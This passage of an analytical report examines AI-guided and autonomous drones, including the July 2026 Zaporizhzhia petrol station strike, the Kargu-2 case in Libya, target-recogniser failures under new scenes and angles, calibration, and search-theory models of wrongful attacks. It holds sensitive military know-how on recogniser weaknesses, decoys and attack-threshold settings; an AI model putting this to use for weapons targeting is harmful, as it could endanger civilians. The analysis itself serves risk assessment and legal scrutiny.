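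Most of the Ukrainian figures concern guidance onto a target that a person chose. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This is a count, not a success rate, so the rise could reflect more drones with guidance modules rather than better modules. In tests that month, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Some improvised weapons get less testing than this, but the tests covered only one kind of target.

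CSIS puts the average recognition range in combat at about a kilometre, up from 300 metres, and reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine's new interceptor had automated 95 per cent of an engagement with a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. But the operator still sees the targets, selects one and gives the command to attack, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). The remaining 5 per cent therefore includes the choice of target, so the interceptor is semi-autonomous.

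Semi-autonomous and autonomous drones are hard to tell apart from outside, because they can have the same airframe, camera and computer. A unit could turn one into the other by loading different software. Jamming could also do it in flight, depending on what the drone does when it loses its signal. Ukraine's Security Service said that drones that lost their signal in Operation Spiderweb, its 2025 attack on Russian airbases, would follow a planned route under AI guidance and set off their warheads at a designated target (International Business Times, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). People had already chosen that target. If designers had instead programmed the drones to look for any aircraft, enemy jamming would have turned semi-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones.

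### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. At least one was a version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that normally needs an operator and a radio link, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and onboard software was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August and summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

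The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the tanks, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

Reports from the day differ. That evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported two dead and nine injured, and quoted the regional governor as saying a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station. The governor also said Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. The early reports may therefore have merged several hits, and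 the later account of the wall seems more reliable because investigators had time to examine the site.

Accounts also differ on how specific the operators' instructions were. The Insider says they sent the drone to a particular station, whereas Hindustan Times says it was to search an area for something from a category it had been trained on. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, describes an even looser task for such drones. An operator can give the drone a direction and a picture of a warehouse, and it attacks the first one it finds. Which warehouse it hits would then depend on the order in which it passes them.

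### What the wreckage showed

| Claim | Evidence | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could steer the drone after launch | Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas, and the group sent no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials and forensic investigators |
| The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs from 249 dollars | Reporters photographed modules from two drones | Nvidia, which makes the computer, identified it from the photographs |
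| Developers had trained the software to attack certain kinds of object | Specialists read unencrypted code and terrain images on the module | Ukrainian officials and drone experts |
| The drone was heading for the propane tanks | Investigators inferred this from the code and the flight towards the station | Ukrainian experts, as the most likely explanation |

Sources outside Ukraine have confirmed only the hardware. The two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in other attacks. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. Ukrainian officials say they read the module from that drone too.

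Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the drone could have followed a programmed route to a fixed point, so its missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target. The claim that software chose it therefore depends on the code, which only Ukrainian specialists seem to have examined. Most descriptions of the code mention propane tanks, but Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* lists petrol stations among the types of target. If the software was looking for a whole station, and operators had already sent the drone to one, the software had much less left to choose.

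Such evidence is also easy to lose. Beskrestnov found that a Molniya of this type had a separate circuit to blow it up if someone opened the top cover. If no drones had landed intact, investigators might have had little evidence beyond a broken circuit board and the absence of an antenna.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings about the attack hold up, it is the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita includes this condition, but several news reports repeat her claim as fact. The drone probably selected its target itself, but this has not yet been established.

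### What a better recogniser would have changed

The harm to civilians came from several decisions and failures, and better image recognition would have affected few of them. Nothing in the published findings shows that the software mistook people or a block of flats for a target.

The Center for Information Resilience, which investigates war crimes, recorded 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). Viktor Kevliuk, a Ukrainian defence expert, thinks the campaign mainly targets civilians, to disrupt daily life and restrict fuel near the front, but he also says that Ukrainian troops rely heavily on commercial stations. The people who chose these targets may have wanted to deprive soldiers of fuel, frighten drivers, or both, and more accurate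 target recognition would have helped them with either aim.

This is also why the strike was probably not a tasking error. Nobody has produced evidence that the commander wanted anything other than an attack on that station. Whether the strike was lawful is a separate question. The rule of proportionality would apply even if soldiers' use of the station made it a military objective.

If the drone did pick out the propane tanks, its recognition system worked as its developers intended. As in the hypothetical case of the launcher parked beside a bus full of people, a better detector would not have protected anyone nearby.

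The collision with the wall looks like a failure of navigation or steering. A program can recognise a propane tank in a picture without measuring how far away a building is. Better recognition might have helped indirectly by letting the drone find the tanks from further off and line up a clear approach, but that is speculation. Better steering might have saved the three people who died, but it might also have killed others, since the drone would then have reached the tanks, which were at a station in a city. The attackers may have considered the miss a failure and the deaths acceptable or even welcome.

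Nobody could abort the attack, because the drone had no antenna to receive a command. Designers could try using software that breaks off an attack when it detects people near the target, but it would have to be trained to recognise reasons to stop, which is a different task from finding tanks. A working radio link would have helped only if the operator had been willing to abort, and a crew that knowingly sends a drone to a city petrol station may not be.

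Without a link, the launching unit also gets no video back, so it may not learn that its drones are flying into walls. This is a serious loss for an experimental weapon, which the Molniya seems to have been. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and early Ukrainian assessments name two formations that try out new drone technology there. However, three days before the strike, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using the autonomous version "en masse" around the city (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). In either case, the testing was happening over a populated city. It is unknown whether a Russian authority had formally approved it, so the strike can only provisionally be called improvised use.

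Defenders have since made propane tanks harder to target. Tom's Hardware describes plastic sheeting placed at odd angles around tanks in Zaporizhzhia to confuse image recognition. Owners elsewhere in Ukraine have removed their tanks or encased them in concrete. A drone that arrives at a station and finds no recognisable tank could keep searching, pick something similar or crash, depending on what rule, if any, its designers wrote for failed searches.

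### Earlier claims from Libya and Ukraine

Reports of weapons selecting their own targets in combat go back at least to Libya in 2020. The best-known case concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and can fly under manual control or by machine vision. It comes from a brief passage in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021), which transmitted the panel's final report to the Security Council. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" (quoted in KPBS, 2021) had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that these systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

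The passage doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a person and killed him. The word "or" leaves open which weapons made the attacks, and even if a weapon was programmed to allow autonomous attack, the crew may not have used that program that day. According to a commentary in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the panel reported significant casualties but did not say outright that unsupervised machines had caused them. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a denial from the manufacturer, STM. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the case had crossed the threshold. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack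 Drone* observes that the panel also did not say whether anyone used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

A more specific claim comes from Ukraine, but it relies on a drone manufacturer's account. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the story from New Scientist, describes the test as a one-off. The journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), still treats the claim as unconfirmed.

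If the account is right, the task left the recognition software with very little to do. "Everything" includes tanks, ambulances and soldiers with their hands up, so the safety of the test depended on the commander knowing that only enemy fighters were in the area and that none of them would surrender. That may have been a reasonable guess for a few minutes on a particular stretch of front line. Reusing the same instruction near a village would be far more dangerous, even with identical drones.

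Ukraine has tried narrower tasks since then. Fedorov told the New York Times that in 2026 Ukraine had tested fully autonomous systems against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said the tests had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. If the drones had no communications link, his claim would have to be based on other observations, such as satellite images or reports from people on the ground.

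## Why target recognition fails outside its tested conditions

A drone permitted to attack only rocket launchers depends on its recogniser, the program that sorts what the sensors detect into categories. Developers train the recogniser on example images. It can be very accurate on similar images and much less accurate on others, while its confidence score stays high.

### From an image to a category and a score

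Recognition usually has two stages. As *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains for radar images, detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification then identifies the object in each part.

The classifier is typically a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It passes the image, as a grid of brightness values, through a series of layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations such as a row of parallel tubes. The last layer produces a raw score for each category. During training, software compares these scores with the correct labels for thousands of images and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should use, so if most of the launchers in the training images stand on grass and most of the lorries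 on tarmac, grass in an image will raise the score for a launcher.

A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the brigade's munition has three categories, and a vehicle on the ridge scores 4 for rocket launcher, 2 for tank and 1 for fuel lorry. The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The confidence that the vehicle is a launcher is therefore 54.6 / 64.7, or 84 per cent. If the designers set the threshold for an attack at 80 per cent, the munition attacks.

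These percentages always add up to 100, so the formula divides the full 100 per cent among the three categories even for a forestry truck, which fits none of them. Designers can add a "none of these" category, but it will only be reliable for the kinds of other object that were in the training images.

A false positive is an object that the recogniser wrongly flags as a target, and a false negative is a target that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a target reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so the munition would attack fewer forestry trucks but leave more launchers firing.

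A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of the objects it labels with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should have the right label. Testers check this by grouping the answers by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. A recogniser that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports about 60 per cent confidence is calibrated but not very accurate. The results of the check hold only for the conditions tested.

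### The same software where targets are rare

Suppose a recogniser finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. Its testers used a range where one object in five was a target. A brigade then uses it in a district where one object in 200 is a target. The table shows the results for 10,000 objects in each place. In the last column, the false-positive rate also rises to 6 per cent.

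| | 1 in 5 is a target | 1 in 200 is a target | 1 in 200, with 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Targets found (90%) | 1,800 | 45 | 45 |
| Other objects | 8,000 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 160 | 199 | 597 |
| All alarms | 1,960 | 244 | 642 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1,800 / 1,960 = 92% | 45 / 244 = 18% | 45 / 642 = 7% |

In the middle column, the software performs exactly as it did in the tests. It still finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects, but those objects now outnumber the targets by 199 to one. A weapon that attacked at every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five. Moving a weapon to a new place can therefore make it unreliable even if the software has no fault and the objects look the same. To make 92 per cent of alarms right in this district, developers would have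 to cut the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, and they would need far more trials to show that they had done so.

The confidence score goes wrong for the same reason. Suppose a recogniser calibrated on the range reports a 90 per cent probability that a vehicle is a target, which is odds of nine to one. The odds before the image was considered were one to four, so the image multiplied them by 36. In the new district the starting odds are one to 199. Multiplying by 36 gives 36 to 199, or a probability of about 15 per cent, though the screen would still show 90 per cent.

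American Patriot missile batteries faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. The army had expected heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A Pentagon task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. Even a system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after classifying them as missiles, killing three aircrew. The Tornado's loss also had other causes. Its identification signal did not get through, and the battery lacked much of its communications equipment.

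### Experiments with new scenes and angles

In practice, the objects and their surroundings usually change along with the mix. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how far recognisers rely on the surroundings in images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on MSTAR, a set of such images from the 1990s showing ten military vehicles. Shaya blacked out the vehicles, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on the result. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

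A high score of this kind can fall sharply in a new place. Shaya also used a newer set of radar images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. A network trained on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes named 97 per cent of vehicles correctly in further images from those two scenes, but only 23 per cent in urban, factory and woodland scenes. Hiding most of the background raised that to 31 per cent, so misleading surroundings explain part of the fall but not most of it. Trees and buildings also block the radar and add echoes.

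The team that built this set reported its own tests in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). They tried ten networks under several kinds of change.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of the ten networks |
|---|---|
| None (random split of the same images) | 96% |
| Radar frequency band | 89% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 85% |
| Steepness of the view | 43% |
| Scene | 34% |
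| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29% |

The networks trained on 24,361 images for both the polarisation test and the steepness test, so a shortage of training data can't explain the pattern. Geometry and surroundings evidently matter more than the radar's settings. Even these tests were fairly easy in one respect, because the team collected the images in dry weather, mostly with light winds.

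Shaya examined steepness more closely, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Training on more angles did not help unless one of them was closer to the test angle. This is a problem for a loitering munition, which may search at a shallow angle and then dive steeply at the target.

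Detectors that use infrared cameras, which record heat, have similar trouble. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on three sets of drone images. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found vehicles and drew boxes around them. It scored 63 on new images from the same sets, 51 on a set with a similar viewpoint and 26 on a set filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Even a detector trained on part of that last set scored only 52, which suggests that the set is also harder in itself and that unfamiliarity accounts for about 27 of the 38 points lost.

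In the same experiment, the researchers also used a model to turn ordinary photographs of the low-altitude setting into artificial infrared images. Training on these together with greyscale copies of the photographs raised the score from 26 to about 42. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement with ordinary aerial photographs. Four detectors trained on images of New Zealand scored between 53 and 63 per cent in Utah, and between 69 and 75 per cent after adaptation. The adaptation needed only Utah images labelled by whether they contained a car.

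An armed force could in principle do the same before an operation, using reconnaissance photographs of the district. This is probably the best answer to the claim that recognisers can't cope with new places. But the force would need recent images of an area the enemy may control, and earlier trials would not cover the updated recogniser, as with any software update. General-purpose detectors, which search for any object a user names in words, did much worse in the Utah experiment, at 9 to 18 per cent, though newer ones may do better.

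Most of these images show civilian vehicles that nobody was trying to hide. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) came closer to combat conditions by using 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. A general-purpose classifier was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The paper links the difference to video quality. An average over all three videos would have hidden the 45 per cent result.

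Evidence on camouflage is mostly anecdotal. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker who commented on the Minab strike, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged. These missed targets are false negatives, but an enemy can also use decoys to cause false positives. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a civilian experiment in which researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a recogniser identified the apple as an iPod.

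There is even less evidence on the effect of seasons. None of these vehicle experiments isolated the effect of snow, so the example of the forestry truck on the winter ridge remains plausible but untested. *SULAND v2* (2026) lists season, soil and vegetation among the changes that can also affect landmine detectors, but notes that few studies have tested detectors under such changes.

### The Air Force and Maven figures

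Articles about military AI often repeat that an American targeting program had 25 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent confidence. The figures come from spoken remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The story dates from December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) published its opening.

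Simpson described an experimental program that first received images of a single missile taken at a slanting angle, then images from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost straight above. With the second sensor's images, he said, the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with the second sensor's data.

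The remarks illustrate bad calibration well, but they are weak evidence about recognisers in general. Defense One did not give the program's name, the number of images or the method of measuring confidence. No later results from the program seem to be public. Shaya's fall to 26 per cent across a 45-degree gap supports the same conclusion, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence, since Shaya's network had to choose among 40 vehicle types.

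Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identifies about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the analysts worked with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Military Times, which attributes the numbers to Pentagon data, puts Maven's success rate below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

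Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported an older, higher figure of about 80 per cent for Maven's first algorithm, a week into combat trials. The difference doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the early algorithm labelled people, vehicles and buildings in video from one type of drone, while the later system drew on satellites and other sources. None of these reports explains how accuracy was measured.

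The 60 per cent figure is about two years old, but Military Times still gave it in the present tense in March 2026, in an article that also reported Maven's promotion to an official programme across the US military branches. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the software with a tenfold increase in the number of targets American forces can strike in a day, which is a measure of speed, not accuracy. No newer accuracy figure appears to be public, and developers have probably replaced the recognition models since 2024, so outsiders cannot tell whether the current system is more or less accurate.

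### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A weapon would be safer if it could recognize when an image was unlike anything in its training and hold its fire. The simplest method is to reject any object whose highest confidence score is low. This works only if unfamiliar objects get low scores, and Simpson's program suggests they may not.

Distance methods check whether a new image resembles the training images. Before computing its final scores, the network reduces each image to a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers that summarise its patterns. Software stores the lists for the training images, measures the distance from the new image's list to the nearest stored one, and rejects the object if that distance is too great. But the network learns to keep only the patterns that separated its training categories. If a row of long cylinders was enough to identify a launcher, the network may discard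 the bark and sawn ends of the logs on a forestry truck. The truck's list will then be close to the launchers' lists, and the software may not reject it.

Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and reject an object if they disagree about it. The networks usually learn from the same images, so they can all pick up the same misleading pattern and agree on a wrong answer. Human reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer if they consult the same outdated database.

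Researchers test methods for rejecting unfamiliar images on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Each method scores every image by how strange it is and rejects those that score above a threshold. Researchers vary the threshold and plot the share of unfamiliar images rejected against the share of familiar images wrongly rejected. *ATRNet-STAR* mentions this plot, the receiver operating characteristic curve, as a tool for judging outlier rejection. The area under the curve is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

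A method for screening out unfamiliar objects can have a high area under the ROC curve and still make many errors at the threshold a unit uses. Suppose commanders accept that the munition will ignore 5 per cent of real launchers, and at that threshold the method screens out 80 per cent of forestry trucks. The other 20 per cent still go on to the recogniser, which has no category for forestry trucks.

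The score also depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. Trucks with stacked logs are much harder to distinguish from rocket launchers than holiday photographs are. Testers can include only the situations they have thought of. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. If that never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to expect it. Alblas and colleagues tried to find such weaknesses faster by having a vision-language model, which relates images to words, group test images by their surroundings. They concluded that it could assist human testers but not yet replace them.

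Shaya's results show how a network can mistake an unfamiliar object for a familiar one. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at both a shallow and a steep angle, while ten other types had only shallow ones. When tested at the steep angle, 45 degrees from the shallow one, the network identified 9 per cent of the images of those ten types correctly. It would have identified 22 per cent correctly if no vehicle type had had steep training images. It misidentified nearly 90 per cent of these images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those types. Shaya describes such identifications as confident, but the published tables include only counts of the names the network gave, not its confidence scores.

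Shaya suggests a check that does not depend on the network. The aircraft's instruments record the viewing angle, so software can compare it with the angles in the training images for each category and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. A weapon without a link to an analyst would have to break off the attack instead. The same approach could work for the time of day or the altitude, but not for camouflage, because no instrument measures how well a net hides a truck.

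None of these methods would detect the problem in the base-rate example, because every object in the new district looks familiar. The share of objects flagged might reveal it. The recogniser flagged about 20 per cent of objects on the test range but flags 2.4 per cent in the new district. That is barely above its false-positive rate of 2 per cent, which suggests that most of the alarms are false. A single munition probably scans too few objects in 40 minutes to reveal the drop, so someone would have to pool records from many flights.

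### Recognising an object and judging its status

Even a recogniser that never confused a log truck with a launcher could not determine which targets the weapon may lawfully attack. The same model of lorry can carry flour to a bakery or shells to an artillery battery. The two lorries may look identical from above, but their legal status depends on what people are using them for.

The law protects a soldier as soon as he raises his hands to surrender, but the label "soldier" is still correct. Developers could train a recogniser on images of surrender, though they would have few real examples, and people surrender in different ways. A badly wounded soldier may make no gesture at all. If the recogniser missed a surrender, the weapon could kill someone who had given up.

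A person's status is also harder to label than an object. When developers collect images of launchers, someone can inspect the vehicle to confirm the label. A photograph of a farmer on the phone near a front line doesn't show whether he is reporting troop positions or talking to his daughter, and two lawyers might label it differently. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add that uniforms and legal definitions can change during a war, so a system that recognises combatants may become less accurate even if nobody alters it.

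People make this mistake too. Lawfare describes the victims of the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 as "misidentified individuals", and seven of the ten people killed were children. The operators correctly saw a man driving a car, but they were wrong about who he was and what he was doing. Sharper image recognition would not have corrected that error.

A tank or an air-defence radar is almost always a military objective, so recognising one answers most of the question of distinction, but not whether an attack would be proportionate. Even then, the tank's crew may be surrendering. Recognising a lorry or a person leaves the question of distinction almost entirely open.

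## Calculating how a task changes the chance of a wrongful attack

The harm a weapon will do depends on its task and design as well as its recogniser's error rate. The task determines how many lookalikes the weapon encounters, and the design determines how many of them it can attack before somebody stops it.

### What makes a failing weapon more destructive

Scharre breaks damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before it stops or a person stops it, into several factors. One is the weapon's inherent hazard, which depends on its armament and the kind of target it attacks. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. The other factors are the time between the failure and its correction, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon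 can cover. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

Some of these factors limit one another's effect. If a drone with six missiles can attack every two minutes, and its operators need ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the drone, it can make about five wrongful attacks. With two missiles, it could make at most two, however slowly the operators reacted.

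Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars: the Harpy, the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM), and two hypothetical drones. A crew fires the HARM at a known or likely radar. All four weapons could use the same sensor and software, and Scharre asks what would happen if that software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong targets it could attack | How people can limit the damage |
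|---|---|---|---|
| HARM (semi-autonomous) | About four and a half minutes of flight, near one radar | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy (autonomous) | More than two and a half hours, over a wide area | One | Launch no more, though those in the air may be impossible to recall |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A wide area, but a person approves each target | One for each approval | Withhold approval |
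| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, over thousands of miles | As many as its ammunition allows | Keep it from flying again after it returns |

A drone that returns to base also creates a risk that a Harpy does not. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because the Harpy cannot be recovered. But a commander might send an armed drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun, and a fully autonomous drone could attack a real enemy radar and start a war.

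Scharre's comparison is persuasive, but it combines the likelihood of a wrongful attack with its severity. He says the Harpy has more damage potential than the HARM because it has more time and space in which to find a wrong target. However, each weapon can destroy only one object, so if the warheads are the same size, the longer search mostly affects the likelihood, which can be calculated separately.

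### A model of the search

The mathematics comes from operations research, the study of military and industrial decisions with quantitative methods. Bernard Koopman laid the foundations of search theory in the 1940s, while the Allies were hunting German submarines. His work did not cover searchers that destroy themselves when they attack. Jacques (2002) added these for the US Air Force in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. Such a munition can reach the real target only if it has not already attacked a lookalike.

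In the simplest version, a munition with one warhead sweeps once across an area A that contains one target at a random position. Lookalikes are scattered at random with an average density d. The munition wrongly attacks each lookalike it meets with probability p, and it recognises the target, if it gets that far, with probability r. Let

a = d × p × A

This is the average number of lookalikes the munition would attack if it had unlimited warheads and searched the whole area.

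Suppose the target lies a fraction x of the way through the search. On average, the munition would have attacked a × x lookalikes before reaching it. For events scattered at random, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of none as e^(−ax). The target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the next step is to average e^(−ax) over every x from 0 to 1, which gives (1 − e^(−a))/a. The munition must then also recognise the target, so:

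- probability of attacking the target = r × (1 − e^(−a))/a
- probability of attacking nothing = (1 − r) × e^(−a)
- probability of attacking a lookalike = whatever remains

The munition attacks nothing only if it overlooks the target and mistakes no lookalike in the whole area for a target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives the same formulas in different notation and credits the underlying work to an earlier chapter by Jacques and Pachter.

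### Five versions of one task

The brigade commander's munition searches 25 square kilometres for a rocket launcher. If there are two lorries per square kilometre that might fool it (d = 2), and it wrongly attacks one in a hundred of those it meets (p = 0.01), then a = 2 × 0.01 × 25 = 0.5. Provided it has not yet reached the launcher, the probability that it has not been fooled is 100 per cent at the start of the search, 78 per cent halfway through and 61 per cent at the end. The average over the search is 79 per cent. If the munition recognises a launcher four times in five (r = 0.8), its chance of hitting the launcher is 0.79 × 0.8, or 63 per cent.

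| Version of the task | Enemy launcher attacked | Wrongful attack | Nothing attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 square kilometres, as planned | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 100 square kilometres | 35% | 63% | 3% |
| 25 square kilometres, but p is 0.04 | 35% | 63% | 3% |
| 25 square kilometres, but the launcher has left | 0% | 39% | 61% |
| 25 square kilometres in the wrong valley, with one allied launcher | 0% | 88% | 12% |

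(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Only the product of d, p and A enters the formula, so making the area four times as large has the same effect as making the recogniser wrong four times as often. An officer who doubles each side of the search box as a precaution raises the chance of a wrongful attack as much as a snowfall that increases the recogniser's error rate from 1 to 4 per cent. The officer may not notice the added risk, because the munition has passed all its trials and its software has not changed.

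The last two rows show the effect of wrong information. If the launcher has driven off, the munition has no legitimate target and keeps searching until it mistakes something else for a launcher or runs out of time. Jacques allows for this by multiplying the chance of success by the probability that the target is in the area. If the munition is sent to the wrong valley, it recognises an ally's launcher as readily as an enemy's, so the 63 per cent chance of hitting the enemy becomes a 63 per cent chance of hitting an ally. The chance of hitting a lorry remains 25 per cent.

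Jacques calls the rate of false attacks per square kilometre (d × p) the most important factor in the success of such munitions. In his example of a 50-square-kilometre search for one target, success falls rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01, and in the commander's case it is 0.02. Jacques adds that the rate depends on the target and the surroundings as well as the munition. It would be much lower for a search for Scud missile launchers in a desert than for a search for a command van around a motorway junction.

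### Choosing how readily the munition attacks

Designers cannot set p and r independently, because lowering the confidence threshold for an attack raises both. Kish and colleagues worked out the best setting for a search in which a munition would pass about 25 lookalikes. The setting that gave the highest chance of hitting the target, 54 per cent, also gave a 32 per cent chance of a false attack. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, the chance of hitting the target fell only to 48 per cent. That seems a good trade-off, which a planner who considered only hits on the target would have missed.

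Kish and colleagues also let the setting change during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best plan for hitting the target is to start cautiously and become steadily less selective. Near the end, the plan has the munition attack anything it meets, because an unused warhead is worth nothing in this calculation. They call this "go for broke". It shows what can go wrong when designers program software to maximise hits without penalising mistakes. With one target hidden at random, changing the setting improved the chance of a hit by only 3.4 per cent at most over the best fixed setting.

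Sometimes no setting meets a commander's requirements, and it is much better to learn this before launch. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, describes a hypothetical commander who wants more than a 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and less than a 30 per cent chance of attacking anything else. His analysts try vehicles with one, two, three and five warheads and find that none can meet both conditions. The commander has to accept more risk or a lower chance of success, or find another way to attack.

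### More than one shot

A drone with several missiles can attack the wrong object and then continue its mission. The table compares the commander's single-shot munition with a drone that has four missiles and the same recogniser. The comparison assumes that the drone searches the whole box and attacks each object at most once, and that nobody intervenes.

| | 25 km², one shot | 25 km², four shots | 100 km², one shot | 100 km², four shots |
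|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attacking the launcher | 63% | 80% | 35% | 77% |
| Chance of at least one wrongful attack | 25% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.84 |

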